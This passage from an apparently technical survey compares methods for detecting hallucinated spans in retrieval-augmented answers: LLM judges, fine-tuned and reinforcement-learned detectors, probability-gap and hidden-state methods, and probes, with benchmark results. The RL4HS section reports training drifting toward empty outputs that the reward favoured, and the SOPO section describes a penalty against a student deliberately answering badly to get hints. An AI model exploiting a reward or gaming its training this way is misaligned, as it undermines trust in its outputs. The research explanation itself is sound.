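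The method has low recall on conflicts because a contradiction usually has a closely related sentence in the context, where the hidden word has a good match. In one example, a pharmacists' association opposed certain laws according to the source, but had "urged" them according to the answer. The method matched "urged" to "oppose" with a score of 0.787, well above the threshold. All three correct words that Yamada and Arase give as examples scored lower, including "found", which matched "located" at 0.723, so any threshold high enough to catch "urged" would also have flagged those three words.

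The evidence is also least reliable for conflicts. One of the two researchers rated the matches for 700 words. The best match was the exact evidence or lay in a relevant sentence for 455 of 588 faithful words, but for only 5 of 41 words that conflicted with the source, mostly because the method had failed to flag the word.

Masked prediction is also slower, because it processes the text once for every token in the answer, while LettuceDetect processes it only once per answer. An answer of 200 tokens therefore needs 200 passes, which would take about three to seven seconds at LettuceDetect's rate of 30 to 60 passes a second.

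## Using language models as judges and training them to mark spans

A general-purpose language model can act as an LLM judge, looking for hallucinations without labelled examples. The developer gives it the context, the answer and a prompt describing the task, and the model writes out the parts of the answer that the context does not support. Judges without training for this task find much of the hallucinated text, but they also mark a lot of text that annotators accepted. Training on labelled spans greatly reduces these false positives on material like the training data.

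### From quotations to positions

Kovács and colleagues prompt the model to treat the context as the only trusted evidence and to copy each hallucinated part of the answer word for word. The model replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with a list of quotations and an error category for each, or an empty list if it finds nothing wrong. A program then searches the answer for each quotation and records where it starts and ends. For example, if a judge quoted "priority email support" from the free-trial answer, the program would mark those 22 characters.

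Asking a language model for a span's character positions works less well than asking it to quote the span, because the model processes text as tokens and doesn't keep count of characters. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a propaganda-detection project whose developers asked for start and end positions, got inaccurate ones and went back to matching quotations. Another option is to number every word in the prompt so that the model can copy the numbers. This keeps the reply short, whereas quotations get longer as the spans do.

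A quotation may also occur more than once in an answer. Suppose an answer gives 14 days as the length of both the trial and the extension, and only the extension is wrong. A program that searches for "14 days" and takes the first match will mark the trial length as the error. One format in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* avoids this by having the model add the number of the occurrence, which here would be 2.

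Judge models sometimes alter the text they quote from an answer. Kovács and colleagues saw this in a small test of a judge that reasons before it replies. The answers it checked described a code change in words ("in file X, replace Y with Z"). An exact search can't locate an altered quotation in the answer, so the error stays unmarked even though the judge detected it.

A judge can also quote too much text. If it quotes the whole call `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)` when only the invented name `set_active_device` is wrong, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.52.

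### Untrained judges on RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues published the first baselines with the corpus itself. They prompted GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo to find hallucinations, and tested two methods that need more than one model response. SelfCheckGPT compared each sentence with three further answers from the same model, and LMvLM had one language model cross-examine another. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the training portion of *RAGTruth*. The answer-level results were:

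| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 37.1 | 92.3 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 46.9 | 97.9 | 63.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 49.7 | 71.9 | 58.8 |
| LMvLM | 36.2 | 77.8 | 49.4 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 76.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 |

Flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 52, so GPT-3.5-turbo and LMvLM were almost useless. GPT-4-turbo missed few answers with errors, but its scores imply that it flagged nearly three-quarters of all answers, including about six in ten of those without a labelled error. On data-to-text writing, its recall was 100% and its precision 64.3%, the same as flagging every answer would give.

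Scores for locating the errors were much lower, though they have risen with newer models. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several later OpenAI models, telling them to reason in writing before listing the spans. In October 2026 Dong and colleagues reported overall scores for the same models. Their figures for each task are identical to those of Su and colleagues, so the overall scores appear to come from the older runs, with the three tasks pooled.

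| Judge | Reported | Span precision | Span recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2024 | 7.8 | 35.3 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2024 | 18.4 | 60.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | October 2026 | 35.9 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| o3 | October 2026 | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | October 2026 | 32.8 | 67.7 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5 | October 2026 | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |

OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5 in 2025 and has since replaced them with stronger models, so the table does not show how well the best current judges perform. Kovács and colleagues tested a 2026 judge, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra, but only on software code (see below).

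Stronger models do not always score higher. GPT-5 scores slightly below GPT-5-mini, and an untrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 43.6 in the tests by Dong and colleagues. A model that small is unlikely to check documents as carefully as GPT-5, so the score probably depends heavily on how closely a model's criteria for errors match the annotators'. GPT-5 found more of the labelled text than any other judge in the table, but it marked 2.3 times as much text as the annotators did.

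### How much of the low precision comes from missing labels

Some of that extra text may actually be wrong. The re-annotation in RAGTruth-Enhance marked 3.1 times as many spans as the original labels. A judge that finds the additional errors loses precision when scored against the original labels.

The published scores limit how much this could explain. Take the amount of originally labelled text as 1, and assume that the new labels are complete and that spans have similar lengths. There are then 2.1 further units of wrong text without a label. The amount a judge marks is its recall divided by its precision:

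| Judge | Text marked | Of which labelled | Of which unlabelled | Highest possible true precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 3.3 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.00 |
| o3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 |

Missing labels could account for every apparent false alarm by GPT-5 and o3, but not for all of GPT-4-turbo's. These are upper limits, which a judge would reach only if nearly all its unlabelled marks were on real errors. Under the more moderate assumption that a judge finds unlabelled errors as often as labelled ones, GPT-4-turbo's true precision would be 0.57 and GPT-5's 0.95. For o3 the same calculation gives a precision above 1, which is impossible, so o3 must find unlabelled errors less often than labelled ones. That would make sense if the errors that annotators missed are also harder for a model to detect.

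All of this is inference from two separate sets of figures. A direct test would score GPT-5's marks against the new labels.

Missing labels probably explain much of the low precision on *RAGTruth*, but they can't explain the low precision on other datasets, which shows that judges do over-flag. Chen and colleagues report that on TRIVIA+, where several people voted on each sentence, an untrained judge had a precision of 0.601 on whole answers. Since 35% of the answers were unfaithful, it wrongly flagged about three in ten of the faithful ones. On code, where the clean answers are fixes that a project's developers adopted, the best judge had a span precision of only 0.135.

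### Fine-tuning on labelled spans

Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B to take instructions, a context and an answer, and to output the text that annotators had marked. After one pass through the training data on four GPUs, the model reached a span-F1 of 52.7, compared with 28.3 for GPT-4-turbo.

The gain came entirely from precision, which was three times GPT-4-turbo's (55.6 against 18.4), while recall was lower (50.2 against 60.9). Training evidently teaches a model which details annotators leave unmarked and where they start and end a span. It may also teach the model to miss the errors they missed, so the original labels favour trained detectors. On RAGTruth-Enhance, the untrained claim checker RT4CHART overtook the trained encoder LettuceDetect in span-F1.

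Even an imperfect detector can improve a system's output. For each of the 450 test inputs, Niu and colleagues took answers from two models with similar error rates, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Choosing at random gave a faulty answer 52.4% of the time. Choosing the answer with fewer detected hallucinated spans lowered this to 41.1%, and accepting only answers with no detected spans lowered it to 19.3%. The stricter rule left 122 inputs without an acceptable answer.

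RAG-HAT, a 2024 system by Song, Wang and colleagues, uses a hallucination detector to help train the model that writes the answers. The detector marks hallucinations and describes what is wrong with them, and GPT-4 Turbo uses the descriptions to correct the answer. Preference training on pairs of original and corrected answers makes the answering model more likely to write text like the corrected version. The detector has 8 billion parameters and reached an answer-level F1 of 83.9 on *RAGTruth*.

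### Rewarding accurate spans

Fine-tuning of this kind teaches a model to reproduce a list of spans, but not how to work out which spans belong on it. Su and colleagues tested whether writing out the reasoning first would help. Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned for the task, did equally well with and without reasoning when given a single attempt. When they sampled up to 100 attempts and kept the best one, the results were much better with reasoning, so the model could reason its way to the right spans but did so unreliably.

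Their detector, RL4HS, uses reinforcement learning to make the successful attempts more common. The model writes several attempts at the same example, each with its own reasoning and list of spans, and a program scores them. With *G* for the labelled characters and *D* for the marked ones, the reward is:

- *r* = 1 if *G* and *D* are both empty
- *r* = 2|*G* ∩ *D*| / (|*G*| + |*D*|), the span-F1, in all other cases

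If an answer has no labelled hallucinations, an empty list is correct and receives the full reward. Marking any text receives a reward of 0, since there is no labelled text to overlap with.

Training then compares each attempt with the others in its group. An attempt's *advantage* is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

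The reward unintentionally favors empty lists. On a clean answer the model earns 1 just by returning an empty list, while on a faulty answer it has to find the exact boundaries of the faulty spans to earn as much. Su and colleagues found that empty lists received higher advantages on average, whether or not they were correct. As training went on, the model marked fewer and fewer spans, so precision stayed high while recall fell.

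Lowering the reward for a correct empty list doesn't solve this. Suppose four attempts at a clean answer receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. If a correct empty list receives only 0.5, the mean and the standard deviation are both halved, so the advantages stay the same. Su and colleagues therefore halve the advantages for every clean answer after this calculation, a correction they call class-aware policy optimisation (CAPO).

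For the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning gave a mean span-F1 of 50.1 over the three tasks. Reinforcement learning raised it to 54.2, and the correction to 55.9. The correction increased recall from 47.3 to 51.2 but lowered precision by two points. A 14-billion-parameter version reached 58.3, compared with 55.4 after supervised fine-tuning.

#### Whether the reasoning is sound

In one of the paper's examples, an overview of a restaurant in Santa Barbara says it offers catering services, which the restaurant's record does not list. Before training, the model wrote that the record included catering and returned an empty list. After training, it marked "catering services". Its printed reasoning is less orderly than the systematic check of each claim that Su and colleagues say it learned. The model called the catering claim inconsistent without naming a missing field, and it accepted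 a "cozy atmosphere" that no field or review mentions.

Huang, Wen and colleagues, in *RLSeek*, found that when existing detectors reason before they answer, wrong predictions are strongly associated with reasoning that does not refer explicitly to evidence in the source. Such a detector may therefore write an explanation without having used the relevant passage.

Training on span-F1 also requires labelled spans, which are expensive to produce. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), one model invents hallucinated answers and another learns to detect them. Small models can't reliably report which words they falsified, so the detector is rewarded only for judging correctly whether an answer is hallucinated. Generating examples this way reduces the cost of training data, but unlike span-F1, the reward doesn't train the detector to mark span boundaries accurately.

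### Hints from a teacher

SOPO, the training method from Dong and colleagues, addresses another weakness of GRPO. If all the attempts at a difficult example score 0, every advantage is 0 too and the model learns nothing from it. SOPO has a larger model give hints so that a later attempt can succeed.

The student is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and the teacher a Qwen3 model with 80 billion. The student first learns the format from about 5,000 examples, and then trains on 10,000 more as follows:

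1. The student reasons in numbered steps and lists the hallucinated spans.
2. A program calculates the reward, which is the same as in RL4HS. If it is high enough, the exchange ends.
3. If not, the teacher gives feedback with a probability of 60%. The teacher's prompt contains the correct spans, but with instructions never to reveal them. It identifies the first step that went wrong, explains why, and asks a leading question.
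4. The student tries again, up to a limit of six attempts.

Without further rules, the student could learn to give bad first answers to get hints. The final reward is therefore the average score over all its attempts, so a bad first attempt always lowers it, and each extra attempt reduces it by a further 20%. For example, a student that scores 0.65 on its only attempt receives 0.65, while one that scores 0.5 and then 0.8 has the same average but receives 0.52. Unlike a lower reward for every correct empty list, this penalty is not cancelled out when advantages are calculated, because it differs between attempts in the same group.

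In use, the student works alone and gets one attempt. Its span-F1 on *RAGTruth* is 63.3 after SOPO, compared with 43.6 before any training, 58.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 60.2 after GRPO. Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. SOPO mainly helps the student locate hallucinated spans, since its answer-level F1 is 84.8, almost the same as the 84.7 after supervised fine-tuning.

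Dong and colleagues also ran each detector ten times on the whole test set. SOPO's mean score was 63.34, which was 3.85 points above GRPO's (95% bootstrap interval 1.33 to 6.57) and 3.59 points above CAPO's (1.52 to 5.75). They computed the intervals, which apply only to these differences, by repeatedly resampling the runs and the test answers. The intervals don't include the variation that would come from training each model again, and they are a little less trustworthy because the researchers selected the runs by span-F1.

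The style of the hints affected the results. Span-F1 fell to 61.7 when the teacher could reveal facts from the correct answer, although rewards during training were about as high. It was 59.5 when the hints contained only the explanation and 62.3 when they contained only the question. Fine-tuning the student on reasoning the teacher had written in advance gave a span-F1 of 50.1. This supports using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts instead of copying another model's reasoning.

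LettuceDetect-large scores slightly higher than SOPO in question answering (64.4 against 63.9), and the larger RL4HS scores higher than SOPO in summarisation (57.6 against 55.7). SOPO's advantage is clearest in data-to-text writing, which supplies most of the labelled spans.

### Code, tool output and other documents

LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, from Kovács and colleagues, uses plain supervised fine-tuning on much more varied material. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters on the same mixture of edited answers, *RAGTruth* and PsiloQA as their encoder, LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base. The model accepts 32,768 tokens, four times the encoder's limit, and returns quotations in the JSON format described above. For comparison, they gave the same generic prompt to gpt-oss-120b, an untrained open-weight model from OpenAI, on the five new sources. The table gives span-F1:

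| Source | LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | Trained encoder | gpt-oss-120b, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.602 | 0.508 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.588 | 0.331 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.579 | 0.602 |
| README files | 0.866 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia | 0.817 | 0.708 | 0.658 |
| PsiloQA | 0.732 | 0.714 | not tested |
| *RAGTruth* | 0.574 | 0.528 | not tested |
| All | 0.689 | 0.642 | not tested |

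The untrained judge does fairly well on ordinary documents and beats the trained encoder on research papers. The trained models have an advantage here that they would not have in real use, because the same procedure produced their training and test examples. They could learn from thousands of examples that a label covers only the few words an edit replaced, while the judge's generic prompt does not specify such narrow spans.

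Untrained judges do poorly on code. With a second prompt that Kovács and colleagues wrote to explain the coding task, Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion parameters) reached a span-F1 of 0.216 and gpt-oss-120b reached 0.212. Nemotron found 59% of the faulty text, but only 13% of the text it marked was actually faulty. Detectors that judge whole answers did no better. MiniCheck-7B had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50 on a test set in which half the answers are faulty, so it must have flagged nearly every answer.

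According to Kovács and colleagues, the judges treat newly written code as unsupported because it does not appear in the context, instead of checking it against the user's request and the rest of the project. In their small test, a reasoning judge also took a cut-off context as proof that a function was invented.

The mistake is partly due to the generic prompt, which defines a hallucination as text that the context does not support. But explaining the task raised Nemotron's precision only from 0.11 to 0.13. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, which was trained on thousands of correct fixes, reached a precision of 0.60.

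The trained model still performs poorly when valid code does something slightly different from what the user wanted. A wrong field name or condition may exist in the project and look normal, so only the user's request shows that it is wrong. With tool output, the typical hard case is a fluent answer that miscopies one version number, count or filename.

### Choosing between a general judge and a trained detector

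A small trained detector locates errors more accurately than an untrained judge when the material resembles the detector's training data. On the English part of PsiloQA, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B has an IoU of 0.724, while a 32-billion-parameter judge with a few examples in its prompt has 0.400. No untrained judge with a published score on the original *RAGTruth* labels scores within ten points of SOPO.

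For a verdict on the whole answer, the difference is much smaller. Chen and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024 that they gave a carefully written prompt, with a version of Mistral-7B that they had fine-tuned. The table shows answer-level F1, with the TRIVIA+ results also divided by length of context in characters:

| Detector | *RAGTruth*, question answering | TRIVIA+ | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
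|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.617 | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

The untrained judge scores higher on TRIVIA+, mostly because it handles long contexts better. On short contexts, the fine-tuned model does slightly better. Adding three examples to the judge's prompt, or improving the prompt with an automatic tool, did not raise its score on TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues note that judges performed much worse than trained detectors in earlier work, and suggest that better models and a better prompt made up the difference. The *RAGTruth* results are consistent with this, since GPT-4-turbo had scored only 45.6 on the same task.

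Trained detectors work better on some kinds of new material than on others. When Su and colleagues trained the smaller RL4HS model on two of the *RAGTruth* tasks and tested it on the third, they found it competitive with GPT-5, whose mean span-F1 over the three tasks was 42.2. The version trained on all three reached 55.9, so leaving a task out of training appears to lower the score considerably. SOPO, which was trained only on *RAGTruth*, reached a span-F1 of 73.9 on the English part of PsiloQA, but its accuracy was just 69.8% on HaluEval, where half of the answers are wrong. On code, the original LettuceDetect-large had a span-F1 of only 0.17, and untrained judges were hardly better. A team working with an unusual kind of document therefore needs its own labelled sample to test either a trained detector or an untrained judge.

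The small models need less computing power to run. SOPO generates about 750 tokens of reasoning and output for each answer it checks, and took an average of 0.25 seconds per answer with 32 requests running at once. The GRPO version generated 1,250 tokens and took almost twice as long. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B can run on a single consumer graphics card, while Nemotron-3-Ultra needs a server with many GPUs. An encoder needs even less computing power because it doesn't generate text.

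A trained detector, however, needs computing time and labelled answers before its first use. Training SOPO took a modest 316 GPU-hours, but it relied on 15,090 answers that people had already labelled. Niu and colleagues paid their annotators $25 an hour and had at least two read every answer. Using a program to edit correct answers, as Kovács and colleagues did, avoids most of that expense. A judge needs only a prompt, so it is usually quicker for a new kind of document, especially if a verdict on the whole answer is enough.

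## Signals from a language model's internal state and word probabilities

Other detectors measure what happens inside a language model as it processes an answer. Many of them assume that if a word comes from the retrieved documents, removing those documents should make the word less probable or change the model's internal activity. An invented word should be about as probable with or without the documents.

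A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. A developer can therefore feed it a finished answer and record the probability of each token without generating any new text, even if a different model wrote the answer.

### Removing the documents and rescoring the answer

Bouke (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Grounding-Aware Sensitivity by Perturbation (GASP)*, applies the test to each sentence of an answer:

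1. A scoring model processes the question, the full context and the answer, and a program records the logarithm of each answer token's probability.
2. The model processes the same answer again without any context.
3. The program splits the context into five chunks and repeats the scoring five times, leaving out a different chunk each time.

With *q* for the question, *c* for the context and *y*ₜ for the token at position *t*, the main measurement is

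gap(*t*) = log *p*(*y*ₜ | *q*, *c*, earlier tokens) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | *q*, earlier tokens)

The program averages the gaps over a sentence, and a low average is a sign of hallucination. Three words from the free-trial answer show the idea, with invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability with the policy | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14" in "the trial lasts 14 days" | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.79 |
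| "email" in "includes priority email support" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| "not" in "verification is not required" | 0.05 | 0.30 | −1.79 |

The policy makes "14" six times as probable but hardly affects "email". It makes "not" less probable because the policy requires verification. GASP also uses step 3 to find the likely source of a sentence, returning the chunk whose removal lowers the sentence's probability the most. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and found that the returned chunk fully supported 58% of them and at least partly supported 82.5%.

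Bouke tested six scoring models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on *RAGTruth* answers that none of them had written. The gap alone, which needs no training, ranked sentences with an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a sentence is with the documents present, reached 0.597 to 0.666. Comparing the two conditions therefore provides information that the probabilities in a single condition don't.

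Scoring sentences separately also improved hallucination detection for whole answers. With the largest scorer, the AUROC was 0.736 when the program averaged the gap over all sentences and 0.814 when it used only the sentence with the lowest gap.

Methods based on the text's meaning still did better than GASP. On the same sentences, MiniCheck scored 0.831 with the full context, and an untrained judge with 14 billion parameters scored 0.853. GASP's best classifier, trained on all its measurements plus simple baselines, scored 0.773. Adding GASP's measurements did not improve either of the stronger methods. The least computationally demanding version of GASP needs about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation, but MiniCheck needs less than twice as much as GASP. GASP's main advantages are therefore that it needs no labelled data or separate checking model.

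### Following the documents' effect through the answer

A word can depend on the documents indirectly. Suppose an answer says that a trial lasts "14 days, or two weeks". Once "14 days" is in the answer, "two weeks" is easy to predict even without the policy, so the gap between its probability with and without the policy is small, even though the policy supports it.

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, try to correct for this. They use hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. For answer token *i*, their program takes the hidden state *h*ᵢ from the last layer with and without the documents and subtracts:

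Δ*h*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ(with documents) − *h*ᵢ(without documents)

It then estimates how much of this change came through earlier words in the answer, using the attention weights α*ᵢⱼ*, which measure how strongly token *i* draws on each earlier token *j*:

*r*ᵢ = Δ*h*ᵢ − Σ α*ᵢⱼ* Δ*h*ⱼ, summed over all *j* < *i*

A small classifier trained on labelled tokens uses Δ*h*ᵢ and the remainder *r*ᵢ to estimate the probability that the token is hallucinated. The remainder helps the classifier distinguish a word with no link to the documents from one whose support came earlier in the answer.

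Finally, the program smooths the scores, because hallucinated tokens tend to occur together. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that in *RAGTruth*, 90% of hallucinated tokens are followed by another hallucinated token, compared with 0.6% of supported tokens. Furumai and colleagues assume a 0.993 probability that each token has the same label as its neighbour, and recalculate every score from the whole sequence.

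Smoothing can change a token's score substantially. If three neighbouring tokens have scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, smoothing raises the middle one to 0.98. If the scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, it lowers the middle one to 0.11. This removes isolated false alarms, but it can also hide real errors, such as one wrong figure in an otherwise correct sentence. About a tenth of the hallucinated spans in *RAGTruth* are a single token long. Furumai and colleagues also show that smoothing can merge separate errors into one long span.

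The tests of CORTEX used the question-answering part of *RAGTruth* and HalluRAG, a set of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o labelled HalluRAG by sentence, so every token in a faulty sentence counts as hallucinated. Each test used hidden states from one of three open models. The table gives average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. It compares CORTEX with RAGLens and SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states with the documents present. RAGLens, from *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses a sparse autoencoder to break hidden states into simpler features.

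| Dataset | Model | CORTEX | Better rival | Better rival, also smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RAGTruth* | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.569 | 0.427 | 0.519 |
| *RAGTruth* | Qwen3-8B | 0.594 | 0.458 | 0.509 |
| *RAGTruth* | Mistral-7B | 0.547 | 0.424 | 0.528 |
| HalluRAG | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.688 | 0.754 |
| HalluRAG | Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.658 | 0.770 |
| HalluRAG | Mistral-7B | 0.731 | 0.619 | 0.746 |

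Much of CORTEX's lead comes from smoothing, which works with any detector that scores tokens. On RAGTruth, CORTEX led by 0.12 to 0.14 when the other detectors were not smoothed, and by 0.02 to 0.09 when they were. On HalluRAG, RAGLens moved ahead of CORTEX with two of the three models once it was smoothed.

The ablation supports this reading, since removing the documents, the central idea of CORTEX, gave little advantage on its own. With Qwen3-8B on *RAGTruth*, a classifier that used only Δ*h* scored 0.473, compared with 0.458 for RAGLens, which always has the documents. Adding the remainder raised the score to 0.534, and smoothing raised it to 0.594.

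### Reliance on documents and on stored knowledge

ReDeEP and LUMINA separately measure how much the model uses the documents and how much it uses knowledge from training to produce each word. A word is suspect if the model relied little on the documents and heavily on its training.

ReDeEP (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses particular parts of the network to estimate how much a model draws on the retrieved documents and how much on stored knowledge. It finds the few document tokens that certain attention heads, which carry information between tokens, attend to most, and measures how similar those tokens are to the generated word. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, are thought to add stored knowledge, so ReDeEP also measures how much selected layers change the model's prediction. The hallucination score is a weighted combination of the two measurements. Yeh, Li and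 Mallick (2025) object in *LUMINA* that choosing the heads and layers takes extensive tuning for each model and dataset.

Their own method avoids that choice. To measure use of the documents, they replace them with unrelated ones and compare the model's predictions for the next word. Let *P*(*u*) be the probability of word *u* with the real documents, *Q*(*u*) its probability with the unrelated ones, and *k*(*u*, *v*) the similarity of two words' embeddings on a scale from 0 to 1. The context score is

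*E* = Σ *P*(*u*)*P*(*v*)*k*(*u*, *v*) + Σ *Q*(*u*)*Q*(*v*)*k*(*u*, *v*) − 2 Σ *P*(*u*)*Q*(*v*)*k*(*u*, *v*)

where each sum covers all pairs of words. *E* is 0 if the documents make no difference. Similar words count as a small change: if the real documents made the model certain of "film" and the unrelated ones made it certain of "movie", with a similarity of 0.95, *E* would be only 0.1.

To measure use of stored knowledge, they convert the hidden state at each layer into a provisional prediction. If the eventual top word already has a high probability in early layers, the later layers added little. If it emerges only near the end, Yeh and colleagues infer that the model drew more on what it had learned. With *p*ₗ for that word's probability at layer *l* of *L*, *p* for its final probability and *H*ₗ for the uncertainty (entropy) of the layer's prediction, the knowledge score is

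*K* = Σ *l* × (1 − min(*p*ₗ/*p*, 1)) / Σ (*l*/*H*ₗ), with both sums over layers 1 to *L* − 1

The hallucination score of a token is ½*K* − ½*E*, and the score of an answer is the average over its tokens.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether the scores behave as their names suggest. For example, *E* was higher when the model had documents than when it had none, and *K* was higher without them. All four such predictions held in all four models. However, with more than 65,000 tokens in each test, even a small average difference is statistically significant, so these results don't show that the scores are reliable for a single word.

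On *RAGTruth*, LUMINA's AUROC for whole answers ranged from 0.745 to 0.857 depending on the model, compared with 0.727 to 0.806 for ReDeEP. The difference was much larger on HalluRAG, where LUMINA scored 0.915 to 0.990 and ReDeEP 0.677 to 0.787. But judging from the published recall figures, the HalluRAG tests contained only 10 to 20 hallucinated answers per model, so these scores are imprecise.

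### Probes trained on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise hallucinations from a language model's hidden states. The simplest version, described in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), takes the hidden state *h* of one token and returns σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned in training and σ converts the result to a probability. Another version first averages the hidden states so far, using learned weights.

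In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) score a whole answer using the hidden states of an "observer" model that did not write it. The observer processes the context, question and answer once. Their program averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a layer near the middle of the network, compresses the average to 512 numbers and applies a linear probe, which they trained on the 15,090 *RAGTruth* training answers.

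Across four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. LettuceDetect-large scored 0.864 on the same answers, and averaging its score with that of the best probe gave 0.924. The probe's largest lead over LettuceDetect was on summaries, where it scored 0.838 against 0.746. These results are somewhat inflated because they mix answers from careful and careless models, so a detector can score higher just by telling the two groups apart. When AUROC was computed separately for each of the six models that wrote the answers, the probe averaged 0.857.

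On answers from Llama-2-13B alone, the probe scored 0.916 and LUMINA 0.857, but LUMINA needs no labelled data. (Rathmayr and colleagues attribute the 0.857 to GPT-4 and ChatGPT answers, while Yeh and colleagues report it for Llama-2-13B.)

Reading the observer's hidden states worked much better than prompting it for a judgment. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four models whether any part of the answer was unsupported, AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728. They used the same prompt for every model, so better prompts would probably narrow the gap.

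Training narrows it further. Parchiev and colleagues compared probes on Qwen3-4B with a version of the same model that they fine-tuned as a judge. On whole answers from *RAGTruth*, the trained judge's AUROC was between 91.8 and 93.5 on the three tasks, while the best probe for each task scored between 82.8 and 88.0. They also tested how well the detectors located errors in the English part of PsiloQA:

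| Detector | F1 | IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe by F1 | 73.2 | 61.2 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT-large | 73.4 | 63.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B judge, trained | 74.8 | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini judge, untrained | 72.4 | 59.6 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B judge, untrained | 0.0 | 3.7 | 50.0 |

The F1 scores differ little and are a poor guide here. The untrained Qwen3-4B judge marked almost nothing, and its average precision of 51.3 implies that about half the characters in the test answers are hallucinated. A program that marked every character would therefore have an F1 of about 68. IoU, averaged over answers, separates the detectors more clearly and favours the trained judge.

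#### Whether a probe uses the documents at all

A probe can score well without comparing an answer with its documents, because hallucinated answers may differ from correct ones in style, length or choice of words. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested this by giving the underlying model only the answer. On questions about long financial documents, a probe scored 0.97 (area under the precision–recall curve) when the model had the question, documents and answer. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of that score's improvement over the baseline. On a dataset where Gemini-2.5-flash had written the false answers, the probe did almost as well with the answer alone as with the full input.

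A probe that relies on surface cues, such as answer length, could fail when the writing style changes, even if its test scores are excellent. The risk is especially high with datasets whose wrong answers were invented, but natural errors have telltale features too. Rathmayr and colleagues found that ranking the *RAGTruth* answers by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664. When they compared only answers of similar length, their probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881, but they have not isolated other such cues. On HaluEval, their probe transferred well to question answering (AUROC 0.837 to 0.943) and poorly to summaries (0.643 to 0.704).

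### Agreement among repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), needs neither hidden states nor probabilities. It compares each sentence of an answer with further answers from the same model, for instance using an entailment model. A sentence gets a higher hallucination score if the other answers conflict with it. The reasoning is that a model will repeat a statement it has a firm basis for, while its guesses will vary from one answer to the next.

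In RAG, comparing repeated answers shows how consistent the model is, not whether the documents support what it says. If most software plans in the training data include priority email support, a model may add it to the free-trial answer 20 times out of 20, even though the policy doesn't support it. Misreadings can be just as consistent, because each new answer starts from the same ambiguous passage. Conversely, a correct detail may look doubtful if most of the new answers phrase it differently or leave it out.

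In tests by Yeh and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT with 20 extra answers had an AUROC of 0.455 to 0.568 on RAGTruth, close to chance. It did better on HalluRAG with two of the three models, at 0.773 and 0.828, but scored 0.467 with the third.

Other measures of a model's confidence have the same weakness. Parchiev and colleagues tested three of them on Qwen3-4B's answers to questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, using the model's own signals. The three measures had AUROCs of 58.8 to 67.4, compared with 78.4 for the best probe and 87.0 for the trained judge.

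### Dependence on a document is not support from it

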